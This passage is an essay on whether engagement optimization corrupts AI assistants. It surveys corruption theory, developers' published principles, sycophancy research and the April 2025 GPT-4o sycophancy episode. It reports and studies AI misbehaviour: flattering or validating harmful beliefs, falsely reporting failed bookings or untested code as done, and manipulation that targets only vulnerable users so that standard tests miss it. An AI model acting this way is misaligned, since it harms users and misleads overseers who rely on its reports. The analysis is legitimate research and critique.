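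The marks leave some questions open, such as how often an assistant may raise a subject that its user has dropped. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive account and that society will have to decide collectively. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they expect those standards to differ between systems. They warn against deciding by majority vote. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a system trained on the majority's judgments will keep producing it, so it may be better to give more weight to the people it insults.

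### The claims of users, developers and society

Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google, also think that an assistant's principles should come from fair deliberation in society. Their account of alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favors one of them at another's expense, for example by helping a user commit fraud or helping a developer profit by misleading users.

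In the case of the lump, the woman is owed a truthful answer. Other patients are owed assistants that don't send everyone with a minor ache to an emergency room. The developer can fairly ask that nobody mistake its product for a doctor. But if the developer protected itself by having the assistant answer every medical question with advice to consult a professional, it would be favoring itself over the user, even though this would probably reduce engagement.

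Gabriel and colleagues also argue that a person's relationship with an assistant she uses every day should benefit her, preserve her autonomy, and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. The word "unwarranted" matters because dependence as such can't be the problem. People depend on their accountants, and that dependence would become unwarranted if an accountant kept the books in a private code so that clients could never leave.

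The four-party view identifies whose claims count, but not what the user has a claim to. If she were owed only pleasant answers, an assistant could flatter her and still treat her quite fairly. The ideal of a good assistant defines what she is owed, and the four-party view keeps that ideal from becoming service to the user no matter how much it harms others.

### What developers publish

The largest developers have published accounts of what their models are for. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency,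 and acting with care.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Together with honesty, this is very close to helping users pursue their own ends. That help is subject to a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

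Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several principles would already support the answers in many of the added examples, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The example of the woman with the lump would be more useful if she said she understood the risk and wanted no more medical talk until after the wedding. Care might then favor trying once more to persuade her, while human agency would favor dropping the subject.

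Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, gives welfare more explicit weight. Anthropic wants Claude to help people on their own terms and from their own perspective. That includes looking for the goal behind a request, respecting decisions that are the user's to make, and caring about the user's long-term well-being. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value obedience for its own sake, and hopes that its helpfulness will come from care for people. Such an assistant resembles Oakley and Cocking's good doctor, who may not be thinking about health but would change course if her work stopped serving it.

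Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released for public consultation in September 2026, starts from humanity as a whole and concentrates on keeping humans in control. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027. Its premise, in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), is that "people matter more than AI" and that the purpose of technology is to advance human civilization and flourishing. That rules out an AI system that puts its own interests first. It gives less guidance about the woman with the lump, because an assistant could flatter her and remain entirely under human control.

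All three companies say a model should not simply do whatever pleases the user. Their documents show what they have promised, but a reward signal or a release decision can still conflict with that promise.

### One good for many jobs

A skeptic might accept that doctors serve health but still doubt that an assistant serves any single good. The same assistant may debug a program and help plan a funeral. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions benefits in health, science, education, work and everyday life. A good that covers all of these could be so broad that nothing would count as violating it.

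Some human jobs are nearly as varied. A reference librarian helps people with tax forms, family trees and school projects, and the goal each time is for them to find reliable answers to their own questions. Assistants can fail in the same way across very different tasks. One tells a programmer that the tests passed when it never ran them. Another recommends a hotel because the hotel pays a commission, and a third tells the woman that waiting is fine. In each case the user believes she is closer to her goal than she is.

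Helping people carry out their own plans also seems to meet Oakley and Cocking's requirement that a good role serve a key human good, since someone who could never form a plan and act on it would hardly flourish. Many of the plans are trivial, but a role can serve a key good through minor tasks, as medicine serves health even when doctors treat colds.

The skeptic is right that this good doesn't supply all the standards an assistant needs. Nobody can work out from "help with her own ends" how soon a doctor should examine a lump. Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant should follow principles appropriate to the domain it is working in, so it has to use medical standards for medical questions and accounting standards for tax questions. Even then, the account fits some uses poorly. Someone chatting to pass the time may have no end beyond the chat, and companionship may be a good of its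 own.

### Whether the maker decides

A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody designed it to do that. By the same reasoning, if a company designs a chatbot to hold people's attention, that is its function, and it is working properly when it does so, just as a slot machine isn't corrupt for keeping gamblers in their seats. This objection threatens the whole comparison with doctors, since no company invented medicine.

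But makers also tell buyers what a thing is for, and buyers rely on what they're told. Suppose a manufacturer secretly builds a grocer's scale to read 5% heavy. The scale does what its maker intended, but it's still a bad scale, because the grocer's customers need it to weigh accurately. Similarly, a company that offers a product as an assistant invites people to use it on the understanding that it will work for them, and the company can't cancel that understanding with a private design document. Developers have made this reply easier by publishing statements of what their assistants are for, which critics can quote.

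A company could avoid the charge of corruption by changing what it openly offers. If it sold a chatbot as a flattery machine, and its customers understood this, flattery wouldn't corrupt anything, though it might still do harm. Changing the name alone isn't enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the new Model Spec calls the model GPT and no longer "the assistant". But OpenAI still presents it as something that helps people pursue what matters to them, and people will keep consulting it for that reason.

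### Paternalism

Others object that any standard beyond preference is paternalistic. The woman is an adult who asked for one thing, and a company in California has decided she should have something else. The objection is stronger because a default that one of these companies chooses reaches hundreds of millions of people who never voted on it.

This objection to treating welfare as the assistant's good seems right. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own sake, and an assistant that exaggerates the danger or writes to her daughter does that. An assistant doesn't interfere with her choice by declining to tell her, falsely, that waiting is safe. She can still wait, ask someone else or close the app.

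A standard of pure preference satisfaction doesn't protect her independence very well either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system that optimizes for current preferences may shift or manipulate them. It could teach her to want whatever is easiest for it to supply. To forbid this, a developer needs a rule about which influences on her preferences are acceptable, and that rule is itself a standard other than preference satisfaction.

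The objection also overlooks that her request depends on honesty. She wants to hear that waiting is safe because she wants it to be safe. The assistant's answer can reassure her only if she believes it would have been different had waiting been unsafe. If she learned that the assistant says the same thing to everyone who asks, its answer would no longer reassure her. So an assistant that simply grants the request gives her something that only looks like what she asked for.

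Sometimes, though, a person knows the facts and only wants kindness. If the woman has already booked a scan for Thursday and asks for something comforting to read tonight, a lecture on early detection would be useless and rather cruel. The assistant can comfort her without saying anything false. The case is harder if she has refused the appointment and asks the assistant not to mention it again. A good assistant should probably make sure she knows what she is risking, then agree and help her finish the speech.

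## How corruption differs from error, harm and conflict of interest

Critics of engagement optimization need a narrower sense of "corrupt" than the everyday one, which covers dishonest officials, damaged files and spoiled meat. In this narrower sense, a role is corrupted when some other goal would prevail over its defining good if the two called for different actions. So an assistant that gives good advice only as long as that brings people back is corrupted even when its advice is good.

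The other goal doesn't have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* gives the example of police who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice. Similarly, a developer that wants to slow climate change might make its assistant exaggerate the health risks of beef. People asking about their diets would then get answers chosen for a worthy but different purpose.

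Corruption usually involves a pattern. One free hamburger doesn't normally corrupt a police officer, but a steady supply might if the restaurant ends up with round-the-clock protection. Similarly, one flattering answer from an assistant is weak evidence of corruption, but a training rule that favors flattery can affect every conversation.

### What corruption is not

An honest error can be as dangerous as corruption. Suppose an assistant tells a man that he can safely take two medicines together, because regulators published a warning about the combination after the assistant's training ended. The mistake serves no other goal, and the developer would want to correct it once told. Corrupted judgment tends to err in one direction, and the people responsible have a reason to leave it alone. But a consistent direction doesn't prove corruption, since human raters may train a model to be too agreeable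 by honestly mistaking politeness for helpfulness. The developer's response after someone points this out is better evidence.

Corruption doesn't always cause harm. Mitchell (2024), in *On corrupt institutions*, describes a judge who takes a bribe to acquit a defendant and barely looks at the evidence, which would have required an acquittal anyway. The verdict is correct, but she is corrupt because of why she reached it. An assistant that recommends a vacuum cleaner because the manufacturer pays for recommendations is corrupt for the same reason, even if that vacuum suits the buyer best. An assistant can also do harm without being corrupted. It might tell a novelist, accurately and tactfully, that her manuscript isn't ready, and she might give up writing. Showing whether anyone was harmed therefore isn't enough to settle whether an assistant has been corrupted.

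A conflict of interest comes before any corruption and may never lead to it. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) defends what a merchant might consider weak selling, such as showing a shopper competing brands or telling her that nothing available meets her requirements. A developer that takes advertisers' money has a conflict of interest even if its assistant still does these things. It becomes corrupt if the money starts to determine which products the assistant mentions.

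Finally, some roles have no good to lose. A political group might build a chatbot to write abusive messages to journalists, and even if the chatbot did this well, the job itself would be wrong. Under the philosopher Seumas Miller's causal theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organization can be corrupted only relative to a morally legitimate condition, so the Mafia can't be corrupted. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig disagrees, and in *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) he wants a neutral concept that would apply to the Mafia as well as the Church. If the journalists' friends paid the chatbot's operator to make its messages harmless, Lessig could say that they had corrupted the operation and were right to do so.

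Lessig's usage may help someone studying how influence works, but critics of engagement optimization use "corruption" as a criticism, so they need Miller's restriction. They have to show that an assistant serves a good worth protecting, and that something other than that good now governs its behavior.

An institution can be corrupt even if its defining good never governed it. Mitchell judges an institution by its ostensible purpose, the good it claims to do. By that standard, a product that a company advertises as an assistant but has always designed to hold attention is corrupt from the start.

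### Illustration: the weight at which the answer flips

An assistant can be corrupted without anyone choosing to corrupt it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose it can send one of two replies to the person who is about to sign a lease for the soggy cereal café. The honest reply has a benefit of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a return rate of 0.5, meaning that half of the people who get such a reply come back the next day. The flattering reply has a benefit of 0.3 and a return rate of 0.7. The system sends whichever reply has the higher score:

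score = benefit + w × return rate

Here w is the weight on return rate. The honest reply scores 0.8 + 0.5w, and the flattering one scores 0.3 + 0.7w. The flattering one scores higher when 0.2w > 0.5, or w > 2.5.

| w | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Honest |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.70 | Honest |
| 2.5 | 2.05 | 2.05 | Tie |
| 3 | 2.30 | 2.40 | Flattering |

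The flip point is the difference in benefit divided by the difference in return rate, so it varies from one exchange to another. If flattery brought back 90% of a lonelier group of users, with the other numbers unchanged, the flip point for them would be 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25. With w at 2, the system would answer the first group honestly and flatter the second. Staff who tested it only on people like the first group would find nothing wrong. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes the related point that users can't easily see the effects of engagement optimization within a single exchange, because each response can look helpful.

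The weight w can pass 2.5 without anyone intending it. A team might raise it half a point at a time, whenever an A/B test shows more people returning. The café reply stays honest through several of these changes and then becomes dishonest, although the last change was no bigger than the others. Or an engineer might replace next-day return with the number of days a person uses the app in the following week. If that number is about seven times as large, a weight of 1 on the new measure has about the same effect as a weight of 7 on the old one.

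The flip point can fall while the weight stays the same. If raters notice only half of the difference in benefit between the two replies, the measured gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, and flattery wins at any weight above 1.25. This is a realistic worry because benefit is harder to measure than return visits.

A developer that repeatedly releases whichever version brings more people back is giving return rate a weight w, even if it never chose one or wrote it down. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that nearly every optimization loop in AI products, from training on human feedback to A/B tests of the interface, centers on engagement-like measures of individual users.

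By this reasoning, any positive weight on return rate corrupts, since it will tip some close calls. With w at 0.1, a reply whose return rate is higher by 0.2 can be chosen only if it gives up less than 0.02 of benefit. Few users would notice that loss, but it is still a departure from the defining good, so it seems best to accept that corruption comes in degrees. A developer that wanted to avoid it entirely could use return rate only to choose between replies that help equally, which would be closer to how a regulative ideal works in a person.

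### Whether corruption needs a culprit

Suppose a developer's weight has drifted to 3 in one of these ways, and its assistant now flatters the person with the café. Theorists of corruption would disagree about what to call this, mainly because they disagree about intent.

Little, Lipworth and Kerridge (2018), in *An Archeology of Corruption in Medicine*, would probably not call the drifting weight corruption. They reserve the word for intentionally misusing the good offices of an established social institution for private benefit while posing as a fair trader. They point out that, unlike a con artist, who can work alone, a corrupt person needs an institution whose credibility he can borrow. AI assistants have this kind of credibility, since people assume that an assistant is working for them, but in the case of the drifting weight nobody intends to exploit it.

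Little and colleagues would judge the product team differently if it knew what it was doing. They describe how gifts from drug companies give doctors a "beholden-bias", a sense of obligation that can be as strong as a debt. Even cheap pens and bags affect how doctors see a company's products. They have no doubt that the companies' publicity departments understand this, and they conclude that the industry acts corruptly in a technical sense, although society widely accepts the practice. A product team would be acting in much the same way if it knew that flattery brought people back and released the flattery as an improvement in helpfulness.

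In *Rules and Resistance*, MacKay (2021) describes this as an individual-focused account. It protects people who have only been careless from a serious accusation. But Little and colleagues admit that intent is hard to prove and can usually only be inferred from patterns and inconsistencies. Proving it would be especially hard in a large company, because the person who sets a weight may never read the conversations it affects.

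Lessig and the political theorist Dennis Thompson developed their accounts for cases where nobody has a corrupt motive. Lessig compares an institution to a compass. A nearby magnet pulls the needle away from north, though nothing inside the compass has broken. He defines institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence" that undermines an institution's effectiveness by diverting it from its purpose or weakening its ability to achieve it. The influence may be legal and even ethical by current standards, and decent people can carry it out.

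The compass illustrates the café case well, but Lessig's definition doesn't quite fit. By "strategic" he means that others use the influence to bring about the deviation, and nobody is using a weight that drifted by accident. His main example, the US Congress, also fits poorly. Congress is meant to depend on the people alone but has come to depend on a small number of campaign funders. A developer that chases return visits depends on its users, the people it should serve, but on their habits rather than on whether they are better off. Lessig's account would fit better if advertisers or investors were pressing for higher usage.

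Thompson's account of corruption doesn't require a strategist. His best-known case is the Keating Five, US senators who intervened with a regulator on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan owner who had contributed to their campaigns. Senators are supposed to raise money and help constituents, and at least some of the five didn't seem to have typical corrupt motives. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson (2018) identifies three elements in cases like this, none of which is a motive: an official receives something useful to the institution, an outsider gets access or some other advantage, and the two are connected under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures.

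Much of this applies to AI developers. Usage is an institutional gain because a developer needs people to keep coming back if it is to pay for its computers. If the company has a procedure for reviewing whether a new model helps people, but regularly decides by usage figures instead, it subverts that procedure even if everyone involved means well. The comparison is weakest for the outsider, since users supply the gain and receive flattery in return but aren't buying influence as Keating was. Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, would narrow Thompson's theory further, to institutions with fiduciary duties (duties to act for someone else's benefit).

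Thompson also concludes that a government can forbid bribes but can't forbid politicians to seek support, so it has to find them a less damaging source of it. Drug research, for example, needs funding, but the money doesn't have to come directly from drug companies. If engagement optimization is corruption of this kind, telling developers to stop wanting revenue won't help.

Miller takes a middle position. On his theory, an act must meet two conditions to be institutional corruption. First, it must undermine an institution's processes or its purpose, which he takes to be a collective good, or damage the character of someone in an institutional role, or be of a type that tends to have such effects. Second, either the person responsible must have intended the effect, foreseen it or been in a position where they should have foreseen it, or the person whose character suffers could have avoided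 the damage. He distinguishes corruption from what he calls corrosion. For example, a court system may corrode without being corrupted if a government slowly cuts its funding over decades and judgments get worse without anybody being aware of it or able to do anything about it.

For Miller, the drifting weight would be corrosion rather than corruption as long as nobody could reasonably have noticed it. Large developers could no longer claim this after OpenAI had to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anyone who now trains a model on return visits without checking for flattery should foresee the result.

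Thompson objects that Miller puts well-meaning people in the same category as those who seek personal gain. On Miller's view, an honest legislator who takes part in a bad campaign finance system is corrupt if legislators could jointly change the system and don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to Lessig that also answers Thompson. If legislators have a duty to reform the system, as Lessig says, then they must know what it does and what part they play in it, so it's odd to say that participating in it isn't wrong. It's just as odd to say that an employee does nothing wrong when she calls a metric harmful in private and uses it to choose the next release. She is still to blame, though she may share the blame with hundreds of others.

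Much of this dispute is about blame. Whether return visits have displaced the user's good is a separate question from whether anybody is culpable, and the numbers in the café case are enough to settle the first. Mitchell observes that "corrupt" usually describes abusive conduct, while "corrupted" can also mean damaged. For example, systematic cheating may have corrupted the 2012 London Olympics to some extent, but it didn't make the Games corrupt. Similarly, a drifting weight leaves an assistant corrupted straight away, but whether anyone is corrupt depends on what they knew and why they let it continue.

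### Why the pressure doesn't go away

MacIntyre's account is more useful for explaining why corruption recurs than for deciding who is corrupt. His distinction between internal and external goods parallels one he draws between practices and institutions. A practice such as medicine or chess can't survive long without institutions like hospitals and chess clubs, which have to acquire money, power and status to sustain themselves and the practice. MacIntyre says that practices need virtues such as justice, courage and truthfulness to resist "the corrupting power of institutions".

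If the developer is the institution, the practice is making a model that helps people well, which has standards that the developer's researchers and engineers can recognize. That work would stop without revenue, and as models become more expensive, the company must give more of its attention to raising money.

Burns (2022), in *Alasdair MacIntyre on the division of goods*, finds MacIntyre ambivalent about external goods such as wealth and status. In some places he follows Aristotle, who considered them real goods when pursued in moderation. In others he sounds more like Plato, who at times treated them as things to avoid altogether. The business ethics scholars Geoff Moore and Ron Beadle favor the Aristotelian reading and argue that managers corrupt an institution only when they pursue external goods to excess or as ends in themselves. Burns adds that if some institutions are virtuous, and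 all institutions pursue external goods, then institutions can't be corrupting simply because they are institutions. He thinks MacIntyre perhaps shouldn't even say that they tend to corrupt.

Burns's last step seems too strong, since an icy road is dangerous even though most cars get home. But the Aristotelian reading fits AI developers well, because under it they may seek usage and revenue up to a point. The illustration roughly shows where that point lies. For the person with the café, a weight on return visits becomes excessive at 2.5, when the developer's need for those visits begins to determine what she hears.

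### Who is corrupted

The model produces the flattery, but it may not be what engagement optimization corrupts. An agent must internalize a regulative ideal before that ideal can be displaced in it, and it isn't obvious that a language model can do that.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that current models lack character. Other researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and altering these made the model more or less sycophantic, so its internal states do affect its behavior. Zare thinks character requires more. A system would need something like a body to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for it, continuity over time, so that its emotional episodes could add up to a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. A system that lacks these may produce acceptable answers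 with no durable disposition behind them.

A regulative ideal may not require that much, since Oakley and Cocking's examples include the rules of a grammar. Language models can write new sentences grammatically and correct their own slips, so they seem to have internalized a standard for grammar, at least in the sense that matters for predicting what they will do. This doesn't settle whether they can also internalize a standard for good assistance.

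Some evidence suggests that training on a few cases can instill a more general standard. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained only to be helpful. They wrote four sets of principles, or "constitutions". Three came from major ethical theories, and the fourth described an assistant that takes its goals from humans. The one based on virtue ethics emphasized excellence in one's roles. For each constitution, they had a larger model revise harmful answers to fit the principles, then trained the small model on the revised answers.

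In the narrow version of the experiment, the training set had 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples, either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The resulting models behaved more safely across a broad range of dangers, including some that the team filtered out of the training data. They also tended to endorse the ethical outlook of their constitution. For instance, a model trained on a narrow set of consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about strict moral duties.

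This looks like a standard being applied to new cases, which is part of what an ideal does. But endorsing a statement like "I aim to live my life striving to develop my virtues" is weak evidence of what a model will do when flattery would earn it a higher score. Del Pinal and colleagues also found that some constitutions carried over better than others, and that the one that performed best on familiar kinds of cases wasn't always best on unfamiliar ones. Zare proposes a stricter standard, that a disposition should stay stable when the situation and the incentives change. This is close to asking whether a doctor would switch to the better drug if she would lose her bonus by doing so.

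Even if a model has something like an ideal, training can rewrite it. A doctor who takes a bonus for prescribing may feel guilty, because she still knows what a good doctor would do. A model trained on a score with w at 3 may have nothing comparable left, because the training that gave it its standard has replaced that standard. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general. The model also gains nothing from the return visits, so it makes sense to call it corrupted, as a damaged text is, but not corrupt in the way a judge can be.

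A product team can be corrupt, but its members may be involved in very different ways. Little and colleagues distinguish four kinds of involvement in medicine. Some people exploit the institution's good name, and others suspect that something is wrong but ignore it because they benefit. Some work on the project without knowing about the problem or without being able to stop it, and a few identify the problem and resist. A product team could easily include all four: a manager who pushes for the flattering version, an analyst who decides not to look into the complaints, a contractor who labels data, and a researcher who objects to the release.

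Mitchell suggests that an official who complies with a corrupt rule may be innocent if she would have complied just as readily with a good one. By this test, an engineer who implements whatever weight she is given isn't corrupt, though she may still be careless if she never asks what the weight is for.

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have motives. Some, including Peter French, Christian List and Philip Pettit, attribute beliefs and intentions to organizations and think they can be moral agents. Miller believes that only human beings have minds, so only they can be culpable. Mitchell's account makes it possible to judge a company without settling this. He holds that an institution is corrupt when private gain improperly sustains its rules, which can include incentives and unwritten norms as well as formal policies. The motive of a rule is whatever explains why it remains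 in force.

Suppose a company makes it a rule to track how many people return each day, because a sudden drop can reveal that a new model is broken. Its researchers later find that flattery also raises the number. If the company keeps using the number to choose releases because growth pleases investors, it now keeps the rule for gain rather than to serve users. Mitchell allows for this kind of change, in which a rule outlives its original rationale because of the abuses it permits.

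So a firm's decision rules can stand in for motives, at least when we want to find out what governs its conduct, and we can test them as we would test a doctor's motives. The company is guided by its users' good if it would drop the measure on learning that returning users were no better off, and would keep it even if return visits stopped bringing in money. It is guided by the money if it would do the opposite in both cases. Internal documents and past decisions can provide evidence of what it would do, even when nobody can say what "the company" was thinking.

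Mitchell thinks a rule that improperly benefits an institution makes the institution corrupt only if individual office-holders also gain. A company whose executives and staff own shares easily meets this condition, but a charity whose chatbot flattered people solely to increase the charity's donations would not. If corruption is the displacement of a defining good, the charity is still corrupt, because giving the money to a good cause does not improve the advice people receive.

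The harder problem is finding a decision that separates the two motives. OpenAI could have withdrawn the flattering GPT-4o out of concern for users' good or out of fear of bad publicity, so the withdrawal alone doesn't show which motive prevailed.

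## Sycophancy and the pursuit of user approval

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user when that isn't warranted. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering version of GPT-4o is better evidence of its priorities than its decision to withdraw it, because the launch came before the public had complained. Even so, a flattering assistant doesn't prove that anyone prioritized return visits, because sycophancy also appears in models whose trainers only wanted them to be helpful.

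### How training produces agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive comments on poems, arguments and math solutions when the user claimed to like the piece or to have written it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants repeated the mistake when discussing the poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

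To find out why, the team examined 15,000 comparisons in which paid workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labeled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But the workers also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points.

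Developers use comparisons like these to train a preference model, which predicts what raters would choose and replaces them during reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

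Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The judges didn't hold these misconceptions, so they weren't being flattered. They had no internet access and sometimes couldn't tell which answer was true. Some sycophancy therefore arises because raters don't know the right answer rather than because they like being flattered. Some also comes from earlier stages of training, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

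Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. In their model, the chance that a trained system gives answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the chance of that answer before this stage of training, r is its reward, and β measures how hard training pushes toward higher rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model at first endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and that each endorsement earns one more unit of reward than a correction. The share of endorsements rises to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 3. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so pushing harder toward them can make a small bias in the raters much larger in the assistant.

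Shapira and colleagues show that training increases sycophancy exactly when endorsing the user's false belief correlates, across the original model's answers, with exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization. When β is small, this depends on whether endorsements receive higher rewards on average than corrections, but when β is large, a few endorsements with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average for corrections. A model that rarely endorses false beliefs before this training is fairly safe, since with β at 1, an initial 1% share of such answers would grow to less than 3%. The paper also derives a remedy, which subtracts from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

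A penalty on agreement needs care because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They found that human raters are less to blame for sycophancy than researchers had assumed. Raters favored the more agreeable answer by 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, by 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena (since renamed LM Arena), and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments from five countries. Raters often favored agreement where the user's claim was valid.

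The raters differed most over mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer to these by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer's choice of ratings therefore affects how much flattery it rewards.

The Meta team found two other sources of inappropriate agreement. One was the written criteria that developers often give a language model so it can judge answers automatically. The team identified values that seemed likely to make such a judge favor agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. The other source, personalization, had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of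 the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Training on users' own reactions

User ratings are free for developers, but a model usually has more information about the user it is talking to than about a paid rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might do with that information. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round, they trained the assistant on the conversations these simulated users had liked or disliked.

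In one setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting it. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging users to give in. In another, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. The assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors.

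The team then made only 2% of the users in the first setting vulnerable and had the rest reward sensible advice. The assistant learned to identify the vulnerable users from details about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy mostly missed the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to stop lying about bookings and adopt the subtler tactic of questioning whether people really wanted to travel.

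Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerabilities into their simulated users, and concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The results show that ordinary training can teach an assistant to identify and exploit users with these vulnerabilities, if such users exist. They do not show how many real users would reward an assistant for encouraging a relapse.

Meta tried a similar method on real users the following year. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers users would give a heart emoji (Meta's "Love Reaction"). They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They then trained three versions of an assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted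 hearts.

In a live A/B test, the two versions of the model trained to earn heart reactions received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the version that wasn't. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. The most visible change was a more bubbly tone, which is much less serious than encouraging drug use. But when the team optimized too hard for hearts, the model began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

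### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update also involved training on user reactions, through a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI, this was one of several changes in the update, which also included fresher data and better use of memory and feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

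The updated model did well on most standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and decided to launch.

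The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the ChatGPT replies that people then posted. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

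OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, said the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users adjust ChatGPT's personality. In a longer account on May 2, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, listen more to its hands-on testers, and treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. According to Georgetown Law, by late July OpenAI had published no technical details of the fixes and arranged no independent check of them.

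Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a partly different account in their New York Times report of November 2025. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Staff had tested several candidates for the update and called the winner HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

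OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that a version of the chatbot called HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. The team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. The reporters write that OpenAI put performance metrics ahead of these concerns when it decided whether to release HH. Staff who investigated afterward concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

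The two accounts agree that the test results were good, that some experts were uneasy and that OpenAI launched anyway. They differ over what the experts had said. OpenAI's statement might be literally true if the Slack discussion was separate from formal testing, but it leaves out that specialists had identified the problem. OpenAI also doesn't mention that people came back to HH more often, though it lists patterns of use among the things its A/B tests measure. Neither account shows how much of the team's concern reached the people who decided to launch.

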